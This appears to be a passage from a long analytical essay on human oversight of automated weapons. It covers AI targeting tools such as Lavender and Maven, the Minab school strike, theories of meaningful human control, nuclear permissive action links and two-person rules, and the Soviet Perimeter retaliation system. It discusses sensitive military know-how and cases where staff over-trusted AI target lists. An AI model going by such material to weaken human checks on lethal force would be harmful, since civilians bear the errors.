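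Some human supervisors make a system worse than it would be without them. They can cancel correct shots, as the formula for the veto allows, or intervene without understanding what the machine is doing. Expecting a human to supervise a weapon can also lead people to accept a less reliable one. Patriot's developers left known misclassifications in the software because they assumed the crew would handle them. If officials approve a less reliable weapon because someone will supervise it, the supervisor has to catch the extra errors before providing any benefit.

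Hawley doesn't oppose high automation. He warns that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm a crew that trusts the system too little. His argument supports using more automation against such an attack and less against ordinary aircraft, but a battery can do this only if its crew can set the mode separately for each kind of target.

The army's briefing after the war shows how easily this distinction can get lost. It urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units", which Government Executive took as advice against automatic operation. A commander who read it that way would switch the computer to manual. But the British inquiry used "autonomous" for a battery operating without proper links to headquarters, and the remedy for that is to repair the radio. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so they needed a working radio more than a switch to manual.

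## Human approval of targets proposed by AI

A Patriot crew has a few minutes at most to decide whether to fire, because something may be flying towards it. An officer who approves an attack on a building or a person seldom faces such a deadline, but may see less of the evidence, because software has already sifted the intelligence and proposed the target. The officer is in the loop for firing as long as they approve each strike. But witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

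The best-known examples of AI systems used in targeting are Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants, and Maven, an American system that planners used before US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. Both can affect which targets reach the approving officer and what that officer knows about them, although neither is a weapon.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

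Software that proposes targets combines data that may include satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and old intelligence records. It may compare each person or building with examples of what the military wants to attack, then assign a score or a priority. Once someone sets a minimum score, the software can produce a list. Analysts review the entries, locate the targets, choose weapons and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. A commander then approves the strike, often with a lawyer's advice.

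| Step | Possible error | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording intelligence | A building's use changes but its record does not | An analyst with a recent image |
| Choosing examples for the software | The examples include people who are not fighters | The engineers who label them |
| Scoring | A civilian resembles the examples | Testers who check a random sample |
| Setting the threshold | The list takes in weaker matches | The officer who sets it |
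| Reviewing each target | The reviewer sees only the software's conclusion | The reviewer, if the raw intelligence is available |
| Locating the target | Someone else is carrying the phone | An observer watching the place |
| Approving the strike | Civilians are present | The commander, a lawyer or the aircrew |

Mistakes in the examples used to train the AI are especially hard to catch when an officer approves each target. They can put thousands of wrong entries on a target list, and an officer who reviews one file at a time may see nothing unusual in any of them. Testers who compare a random sample of the list with other evidence are more likely to see the pattern. But they can't tell whether a child is in the house just before a strike, so a military needs both sample testing and a review of each target.

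### Lavender

The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, however junior. Officers had previously examined the evidence on each person, which was possible for a few dozen senior commanders but not for tens of thousands of people. Israel also hadn't routinely tracked junior members before the war.

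According to these sources, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes positive unlabelled learning, the technique Lavender probably uses. Engineers label some suspected militants, and the algorithm looks for people who resemble them in the unlabelled population. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Civilians in a war also have good reasons to change their phones or addresses often.

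Abraham reports that officers checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The strike then depended on an estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

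The army rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers may attack. It says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it doesn't use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

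The last claim is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology, but it couldn't document when or how far officers relied on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. Both accounts may also be accurate, if the army is describing its rules and Abraham's sources are describing what officers did under pressure.

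### What the 10 per cent covers

Officers drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 10 per cent is the share of marked people who weren't affiliated with Hamas. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of deaths.

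The true error rate may also have been higher. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. Suppose, for illustration, that a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly. Lowering it adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, 25 per cent of them marked wrongly. The list now contains 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 errors, or about 17 per cent, but a sample taken before the change would still give an error rate of 10 per cent.

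Another problem is the definition of a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of militants included civil defence workers. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have recorded such workers as correct matches.

### Twenty seconds for each target

B. said he did dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 would have taken him 20 minutes, and an officer could approve 1,800 in ten hours. If his account is right, he had time to check each one for longer. The army had decided that junior militants weren't worth more of an officer's time, and another of Abraham's sources openly argued the same.

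Checking only a target's sex catches errors where the person wrongly marked is a woman, but misses all those where he is a man. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and 20 of those 100 are women. Reviewers then catch 20 per cent of the errors and approve the other 80 wrong targets. The check cannot detect what B. said was the most common mistake, which arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

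The next table compares a quick review with a slower one in which an officer looks at the intelligence. The figures are illustrative and assume that no correct target is rejected in either review.

| One officer, ten hours | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 1,800 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals among them | 180 | 6 |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 20% | 80% |
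| Wrong targets approved | 144 | 1.2 |
| Correct targets approved | 1,620 | 54 |

The slower officer approves 120 times fewer wrong targets, mainly because they review 30 times fewer proposals. Per proposal reviewed, they approve only 4 times fewer wrong targets. Thirty officers working at the slower pace would approve the same 1,620 correct targets as the faster officer, but 36 wrong ones instead of 144. At this pace, 100 officers could review all 37,000 people in a little over six days. The army could therefore have checked people much more carefully by assigning more staff and accepting a delay of about a week.

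But even a perfect reviewer might not prevent most of the civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there. The army denies approving civilian harm by category. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the target and three bystanders, and that 10 of the targets are civilians. The strikes kill 310 civilians. A perfect reviewer would stop the 10 strikes on civilian targets and save 40 people, but the other 270 civilians would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

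B. defended the software with an argument similar to Arkin's, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Using software may well reduce the influence of revenge on how suspects are ranked, but people still chose the threshold, the time of the attack and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and several of Abraham's sources described those decisions as vengeful.

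### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, but officials involved in it spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's findings in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

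By their account, the original error was years old. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show the school walled off from the base by 2017, with a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

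Before the war, the site went into Maven with other potential targets. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for planners and commanders. The school became a recommended target for the first day. The officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much because they expected it to flag outdated information. They also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and they blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

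None of this shows that AI mistook a school for a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that the available reporting doesn't establish that a machine decided to attack the school. It also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final authority. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

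Maven may still have contributed in other ways, by moving the site up the list, leaving people less time to question it, or giving them false confidence that the record had been checked. The officials' statements support the last possibility most directly, although it isn't clear why staff expected Maven to check the record. But the database had contained the wrong entry for years, and a slower process that used the same database might also have approved the school as a target.

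The number of targets also mattered. If 1 record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 1,000 targets contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

The rate is invented, but it shows why a process that seems reliable for ten targets may not be reliable enough for a thousand.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some. An army could also use a much simpler program that blocks any target whose record nobody has compared with a recent image.

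UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, and Pentagon officials plan to withhold their investigation report until after the 3 November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't check how much weight its investigators gave to AI.

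Published death tolls differ partly because they cover different groups. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children, which could include some who weren't pupils. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 dead. The higher figure might include people who died later or elsewhere in the town, but this is a guess.

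### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 made "meaningful human control" a central term in the debate over autonomous weapons. It is the proposed requirement that a person have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs in substance. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the phrase's vagueness with helping it win support, and note that even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Most proposals include some version of these conditions:

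- The person knows what the target is, why the software proposed it and who is nearby.
- They have time to consider this information and look for more.
- They are competent to judge it and understand how the software tends to fail.
- They can refuse, and their refusal stops the attack.
- They are responsible for the decision and know that they are.

If Abraham's sources are right, the officers who approved Lavender's targets met few of these conditions. They didn't have to look at the raw intelligence, and the army told them in effect to treat the system's choice as an order. At Minab, some staff misunderstood what the software did, so they lacked some of the competence they needed, even if they had full authority to refuse.

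The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. If a building becomes a school, for example, the system should stop treating it as a target. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

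An automatic gun could pass this test without anyone approving each shot, if its designers and commander had made sure that it fired only at missiles. The system that selected the Minab school had a human approver but failed on tracking, because the evidence that the building was a school never reached the main database. But the test is difficult to apply before an accident. Until the missiles hit the school, officials might have believed that their system tracked the facts.

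Amoroso and Tamburrini are more specific about what people must do. A person must act as a fail-safe, preventing malfunctions from becoming unlawful attacks, and as a moral agent, so that no machine decides by itself whom to harm. Scharre describes two similar roles. The person must also be an "accountability attractor", someone whom a court could hold responsible if the attack broke the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets by default, and allow less only for weapons and uses that states had agreed on. Automatic defences against rockets and shells might qualify for less control, since Amoroso and Tamburrini find them less troubling than the Harpy.

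Amoroso and Tamburrini's default deals better with uncertainty because it protects people before anyone has shown that a system responds to the right facts. But it could block a useful weapon for years while states negotiated an exception. If officials took "control" to mean only that a person approves each target, a 20-second check might satisfy them, though it would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini.

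### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is the wrong standard for more capable machines because it assumes that the machine has little autonomy and that a person manages it in detail. They would rather people command machines much as they do soldiers.

The paper's model is mission command, which many Western armies say they practise. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want, the limits and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result. Under Australian military doctrine, which the paper draws on, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower than command and concerns how others carry out the orders.

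The proposal focuses on decisions that affect many attacks at once. Whoever set Lavender's threshold influenced far more deaths than an officer who approved sixty names in 20 minutes. The decision to order more than 1,000 strikes in a day largely determined how much time anyone had to check a school.

Mission command works between people because a subordinate can understand the purpose, notice that an order no longer fits it, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Even if a commander gives clear and lawful instructions, the software may mark a man as a target because he is carrying his brother's phone. Somebody or something has to catch that mistake, so good command can reduce the errors that reach an approver but can't replace the approver's check.

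### Does the approver reduce risk or take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for situations in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

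An officer who approves targets in 20 seconds could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over. The officer gave the approval, but somebody else chose the training examples and the threshold, and decided how much information the officer would see. If a court punished only that officer, the next one would approve names from the same list under the same pressure. As with Patriot, a nominal approver can also increase risk by making officials more willing to accept unreliable software.

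Elish's idea is about who gets blamed, so human approvers may still be useful. An officer who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check a target more carefully, provided they have the time and information to do so and the power to refuse. The operator can also escape blame altogether. The Los Angeles Times reported that after Minab, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the data, some staff had expected Palantir's software to check the data, and President Trump suggested that Iran was at fault.

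Defenders of human approval can reply that even a quick check stops gross errors. B.'s check caught wrongly marked women because a voice was evidence independent of the software's rating. At Minab, a few seconds with a recent satellite image might have been enough for an approver to question the target, since the site had a football pitch and play markings. The kind of evidence an approver checks can therefore matter more than the time spent checking it.

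Requiring human approval also slows the pace of strikes. Software can propose 37,000 targets far faster than people can examine them, and the delay gives a commander time to learn from the first bad strike before ordering many more. This benefit disappears if the army shortens the check to clear the backlog, as Abraham's sources say it did.

An army could also find out which of its approvers reduce risk by planting files known to be wrong, as airports test screeners with fake weapons. If 100 planted files include 40 civilians with borrowed phones and reviewers reject none of those 40, the review gives no protection against that error. The rejection rate on ordinary files can't show this, because reviewers who approve everything may be careless or may have been given an accurate list. But planted files measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They would include an outdated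 entry like the one for the Minab school only if someone already knew that such entries were a danger.

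## Restricting people's direct access to weapons

Even a careful approval process can't stop someone who fires a weapon without seeking approval. An officer may panic, a mutinous unit may want a war, or a thief may take the weapon. Armed forces guard against this by making it physically or electronically hard for any one person to use a weapon, while people still decide whether to fire. The practice is oldest and strictest for nuclear weapons, where a single unauthorised use could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

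### Always and never

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it a dilemma, because a measure that makes unauthorised use harder can also make authorised use less certain. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wrote that American commanders had been asked "to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

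Suppose 1 officer in 1,000 would launch a missile without orders, and 1 in 100 would fail to launch it when properly ordered. If a launch requires two officers who act independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But the chance that a proper order fails rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50, because either officer can now prevent the launch.

If a second pair of officers could also launch the missile, and the two pairs failed independently, a proper order would fail only about once in 2,500 times, and the chance of an unauthorised launch would still be only 1 in 500,000. Both figures are better than with one officer. But the pairs may not fail independently. If both need a code from the same headquarters, one bomb there stops them both. If both hear the same false report that war has begun, both may want to fire.

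The conflict also affects warhead design. The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. One way to achieve this is to include a part that the warhead needs to detonate but that fails early in a fire. The part makes detonation in an accident less likely, but it could also turn a damaged weapon into a dud in wartime. Explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident are heavier and bulkier, so some weapons can't use them.

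### What each measure is for

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. Armed forces combine these locks with rules about who may handle a weapon and where its controls are located.

| Measure | What it guards against | How it could block a proper order |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Someone has the weapon but not the code | The code never arrives |
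| Two-person rule | One person makes a mistake or acts alone | One of the two is dead, absent or unwilling |
| Separate custody of weapon and code | Whoever holds the weapon uses it without permission | The holders can't reach each other in time |
| Launch from a remote centre | Someone at the missile fires it on the spot | An attack destroys the centre or its cables |

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) applies the two-person rule to the people who assemble and transport American warheads. Each member of a pair has to understand the task, know the safety rules, and stand where they can see a wrong act and respond to it. Nobody may come within about six feet of a warhead alone when it is in its most vulnerable configurations. Someone reads each step aloud before the pair carries it out.

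Launch crews work in pairs too. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes that two people had to turn the launch keys of the American Titan II missile at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers who would launch today's Minuteman missiles sit in underground centres miles from the silos, so they can't get at the missiles by hand and an intruder at a silo can't use their controls. This kind of remote launch still needs a human crew.

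### American bombs on allied airfields

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States restricted access to its nuclear weapons by having a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, hold them until the president transferred them to the military. According to an official history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), custody was split in 1955–57, and in 1958–59 the military had custody of weapons sent to bases around the world. Less than 10 per cent of the stockpile was due to remain with the commission by 1961, according to a paper attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

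When a bomb's nuclear core was a separate part, keeping custody of the core could prevent the bomb's use. In *United Kingdom*, the retired rear admiral John Gower (2019) writes that American bomb assemblies reached Britain from 1950, but Washington did not authorise the deployment of their cores until April 1954. Without the cores, nobody in Britain could have caused a nuclear explosion with these bombs. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon, and air forces wanted complete bombs on aircraft that could take off within minutes. A coded lock restored some of the earlier separation, because the bomb could be in Germany while its code stayed at a distant headquarters.

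The need for such restrictions became clear in late 1960, when members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases. American law required the nuclear weapons there to stay in American custody, but the inspectors found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with operational American bombs, with a single young American sentry on the tarmac. In a well-known account, the physicist Harold Agnew, who was advising the committee, asked the sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. A government appraisal from early 1961, published by the National Security Archive, reports that the committee considered American custody "fictional".

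The inspection didn't convince everyone that the weapons needed locks. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a task force under General Earle Partridge found the existing safeguards adequate to keep the weapons under American control, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on security. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy nevertheless stopped sending weapons to allies until his officials had plans to install locks.

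In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes that such locks might serve:

- to stop "an individual psychotic" from using a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing precautions gave some protection against a lone individual, and expected the locks to make that protection "probably decisive". He also expected them to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, though the available locks could not fully protect a seized weapon. He didn't think the locks would make the weapons themselves less reliable, but a crew that failed to receive the code could not fire. Officials could therefore choose which level of command held the code, and in an emergency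 could even give it to the American custodian beside the weapon. That would restore the old readiness but remove most of the protection.

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. Even the Joint Committee, which had recommended the locks, worried about fitting them to every weapon before anyone had operational experience with them, according to a document in the National Security Archive. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

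Installation took much longer than planned. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no such locks. The military took another two years to finish installing them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the air force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the lock did not restrict the launch crew.

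### A code or a letter

The US Navy resisted coded locks on its submarines for decades because a submarine at sea is hard to seize, no ally has custody of its missiles, and a code might not reach it under water. The navy relied instead on a launch procedure that needed several keys and much of the crew to cooperate. It added a coded control in the 1990s. According to the Department of Defense, submarine crews now need an authorisation code from outside, as land-based missile crews do.

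In Britain, by contrast, neither the Royal Navy nor the Royal Air Force fitted permissive action links to its nuclear weapons, although the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary in 1966 that the weapons needed them. The navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy their orders, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a BBC report from 2007.

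For years the British government would not discuss coded locks on its nuclear missiles. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1995 whether the new Trident missiles would have them, a minister declined to give details (Hansard, 1995). The defence ministry defended its safeguards after the BBC reported that submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. In the United States, Russia and France, by contrast, officers need a code from the head of government, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

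Gower, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the defence ministry, confirms that the submarines have no such locks. He explains that Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy its government and communications. Each prime minister therefore writes every submarine commander a letter with instructions in case this happens. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks on whether such an attack has happened. If the missiles needed a code that had been lost with the government, an order in the letter to retaliate would be useless. Keeping a copy of the code on board would solve this, but it would again give the crew everything needed for a launch.

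Britain thus accepts a higher risk of unauthorised launch to be surer that it can retaliate, but it limits that risk in other ways. Two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate any order to fire, each using a separate set of codes. The launch key is kept on board (The Japan Times, 2025). Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets loaded in peacetime, and they now need several days' notice to fire. That notice gives a surviving government more time to send an order, but doesn't help if there is no government left.

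American leaders face a similar problem. As Blair explained in a 2018 Arms Control Association article, the US system moves the authority and the ability to launch to the highest practical level. It also has to work quickly, since a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 15 minutes. If fewer people hold the codes, an enemy has to kill fewer people to leave the weapons locked. Adding deputies and backup headquarters reduces this danger but gives more people the power to misuse the codes.

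Locks also protect less once a war has begun. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any attack, so the danger of an unauthorised launch rises after a first limited strike. If a crew already has the codes for one strike, the lock may no longer prevent another.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to take them to Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried live nuclear ones. The bomber sat at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next day and sat there for several more hours before an airman noticed the warheads, which had by then been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

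The airmen who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved and loaded them, and the aircraft's crew were all supposed to check the warheads and could have caught the mistake. One member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the dummies.

If five independent checks each miss an error one time in ten, all five miss it only once in 100,000 times. At Minot the checks were far from independent, because each group could assume that an earlier one had done its job. The two-person rule has the same weakness, because two people who both wrongly believe that a missile carries a dummy warhead will handle it together, as the procedure requires, without guarding it as a nuclear weapon.

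The air force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Nobody tried to arm the warheads, so the incident didn't test their locks, but it showed that guards and procedures can protect a weapon only if people know it is live. Physical separation depends less on people's attention. If the airmen had stored the live and dummy missiles in separate buildings, a skipped check would have been less likely to put nuclear warheads on the aircraft. The Department of Energy forbids its staff and contractors to transport a nuclear explosive with anything that could be mistaken for one, and requires permanent markings to tell live assemblies from imitations.

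### Access and judgement

Restricting access to a weapon prevents a person from using it alone, whereas autonomy removes human judgement about whether to attack a particular target. A pilot carrying a locked bomb can't use it without a code, but people still choose the target and decide whether to release the code. Sailors beside a Phalanx gun in automatic mode have physical access to it and can switch it off, but an algorithm chooses its targets.

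Engineers have restricted access to American nuclear warheads without replacing human judgement. A warhead can't detonate until a person enters a signal that indicates human intent, and the Department of Defense doesn't allow this signal to be stored in the weapon. Some warheads contain a system that acts without a human decision when it senses tampering, but it can only destroy the weapon's own components. If a false alarm triggers this system, the military loses a warhead, but a false alarm could destroy a city if the system chose its own targets.

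A military can therefore reduce unauthorised use without accepting the targeting errors of an autonomous weapon. It mainly gives up time and some certainty that the weapon will fire. These drawbacks are more acceptable for a weapon that could kill a city's population and may never be used than for a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile. The ban on Patriot units firing without permission, which followed the second shootdown in 2003, was a similar restriction with the same drawbacks.

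Locks and paired crews can't stop an order that is authentic but wrong. The American president and the British prime minister can each order a nuclear strike alone. Gower writes that two people handle a British launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister's hand, so the two-person rule doesn't cover the decision itself, where a second opinion might matter most. A launched Trident missile can't be redirected or destroyed from the ground, so no one can correct the decision after launch.

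### The crew's power to refuse

People who can't launch a missile on their own may still be able to prevent one from being launched. In a reply published with Gower's paper, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a Polaris missile submarine, says he and a fellow officer agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. He argues that officers are still legally responsible for what they do under orders, so a captain must do more than check that an order is genuine.

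Gower calls this insubordination. If the story is true, he says, the two officers secretly overruled an elected government and left a "gaping hole" in Britain's security. He adds the agreement would have seriously undermined deterrence if it had become public. This suggests much of the damage to deterrence depended on an enemy finding out, although the government was also relying on submarines that might not have obeyed.

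Whether refusal reduces risk depends on what the crew knows. Forsyth points out that a captain on patrol can't question the government about its reasons and may not know the details of the target. A crew that sees only a valid code may refuse a justified order as readily as a mistaken one. But the crew may know whether a crisis preceded the order, and the absence of one is a reason for doubt. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used this kind of knowledge in 1983, when he judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false.

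Armed forces also choose people who are unlikely to refuse. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from training and later discharged him.

Backup crews can make refusal ineffective even if every crew is free to refuse. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, and commands from two of them are enough to launch its missiles. Suppose each crew has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The launch fails only if at least four crews refuse, which has a probability of

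0.3^5 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 ≈ 0.03.

If a submarine captain had the same 30 per cent chance of refusing, the launch would fail ten times as often. The Minuteman crews might all refuse if they had the same good reason to doubt the order, but they would be sealed in separate centres with little time to compare what they knew.

A fully remote system would go further and let a headquarters fire the missile without a crew. People at headquarters would still make the decision, so this isn't autonomy in the usual sense, but it would remove the judgement of everyone below them. It would also do little to prevent unauthorised launches by crews, because codes and paired keys already make these very difficult. A government that removed the crew would mainly gain greater certainty that its order would be carried out, even if the order was a mistake.

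## Automatic retaliation, escalation and the decision to use force

Even when a headquarters can fire missiles without a crew, someone must be alive to give the order. Late in the Cold War, Soviet planners feared that an American surprise attack would kill everyone who could do so, so they built a system to transmit a retaliatory order even if their leaders were dead. An error in such a system could start a war between states, which raises the question of whether automation makes war more or less likely, as well as whether a weapon hits the right target.

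### The case for automatic retaliation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would cost more than it gains. The argument for automating nuclear retaliation has four steps:

1. A state won't launch a nuclear attack if it is sure enough that the victim will retaliate.
2. A surprise attack could kill the victim's leaders, or cut their communications, before they give the order.
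3. A system that can retaliate without them makes retaliation nearly certain anyway.
4. An attacker who knows this has less reason to strike, and leaders who know it have less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning comes in.

A president who thinks the order to retaliate must go out before the enemy's missiles land may act on a false alarm. Knowing that retaliation will follow in any case allows the president to wait and see whether anything explodes.

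Automation isn't the only answer to the second step. According to *Out of the Loop: How Dangerous is Weaponizing Automated Nuclear Systems?* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Britain relies on submarines and handwritten letters, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to officers in some circumstances. An automatic system has to be better than these alternatives, which keep a person in the decision.

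The third step leaves out the chance that the system retaliates against an attack that never happened. Suppose that a surprise attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and that automatic retaliation halves that chance. The system then prevents one attack every 20,000 years on average. If both kinds of war are equally bad, the system lowers the risk only when it launches by mistake less than once every 20,000 years on average. To be 95 per cent confident of this, engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could test the system on simulated alarms instead, but only on the kinds they had thought of. If the system also keeps leaders from launching in a panic, it can make more mistakes of its own and still lower the risk. How many more depends on how likely a panicked launch is without it.

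### Perimeter

The Soviet system, called Perimeter and known in the West as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on it, described it to Wired magazine in 2009, as IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* recounts. In his account, it works as follows:

- A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
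- It monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
- If it detects one, it checks whether its links to the General Staff's war room still work.
- If they do, and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that someone is alive to decide and shuts down.
- If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

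The people in the bunker could then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about how automatic the Perimeter launch system was, and even about whether it existed. In 1992 General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that once activated in a crisis, it would launch all the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. General Andrian Danilevich said that year that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that the system had worked since the early 1980s but that someone had to activate it by hand. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said that engineers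 had designed an automatic version but a marshal had rejected it.

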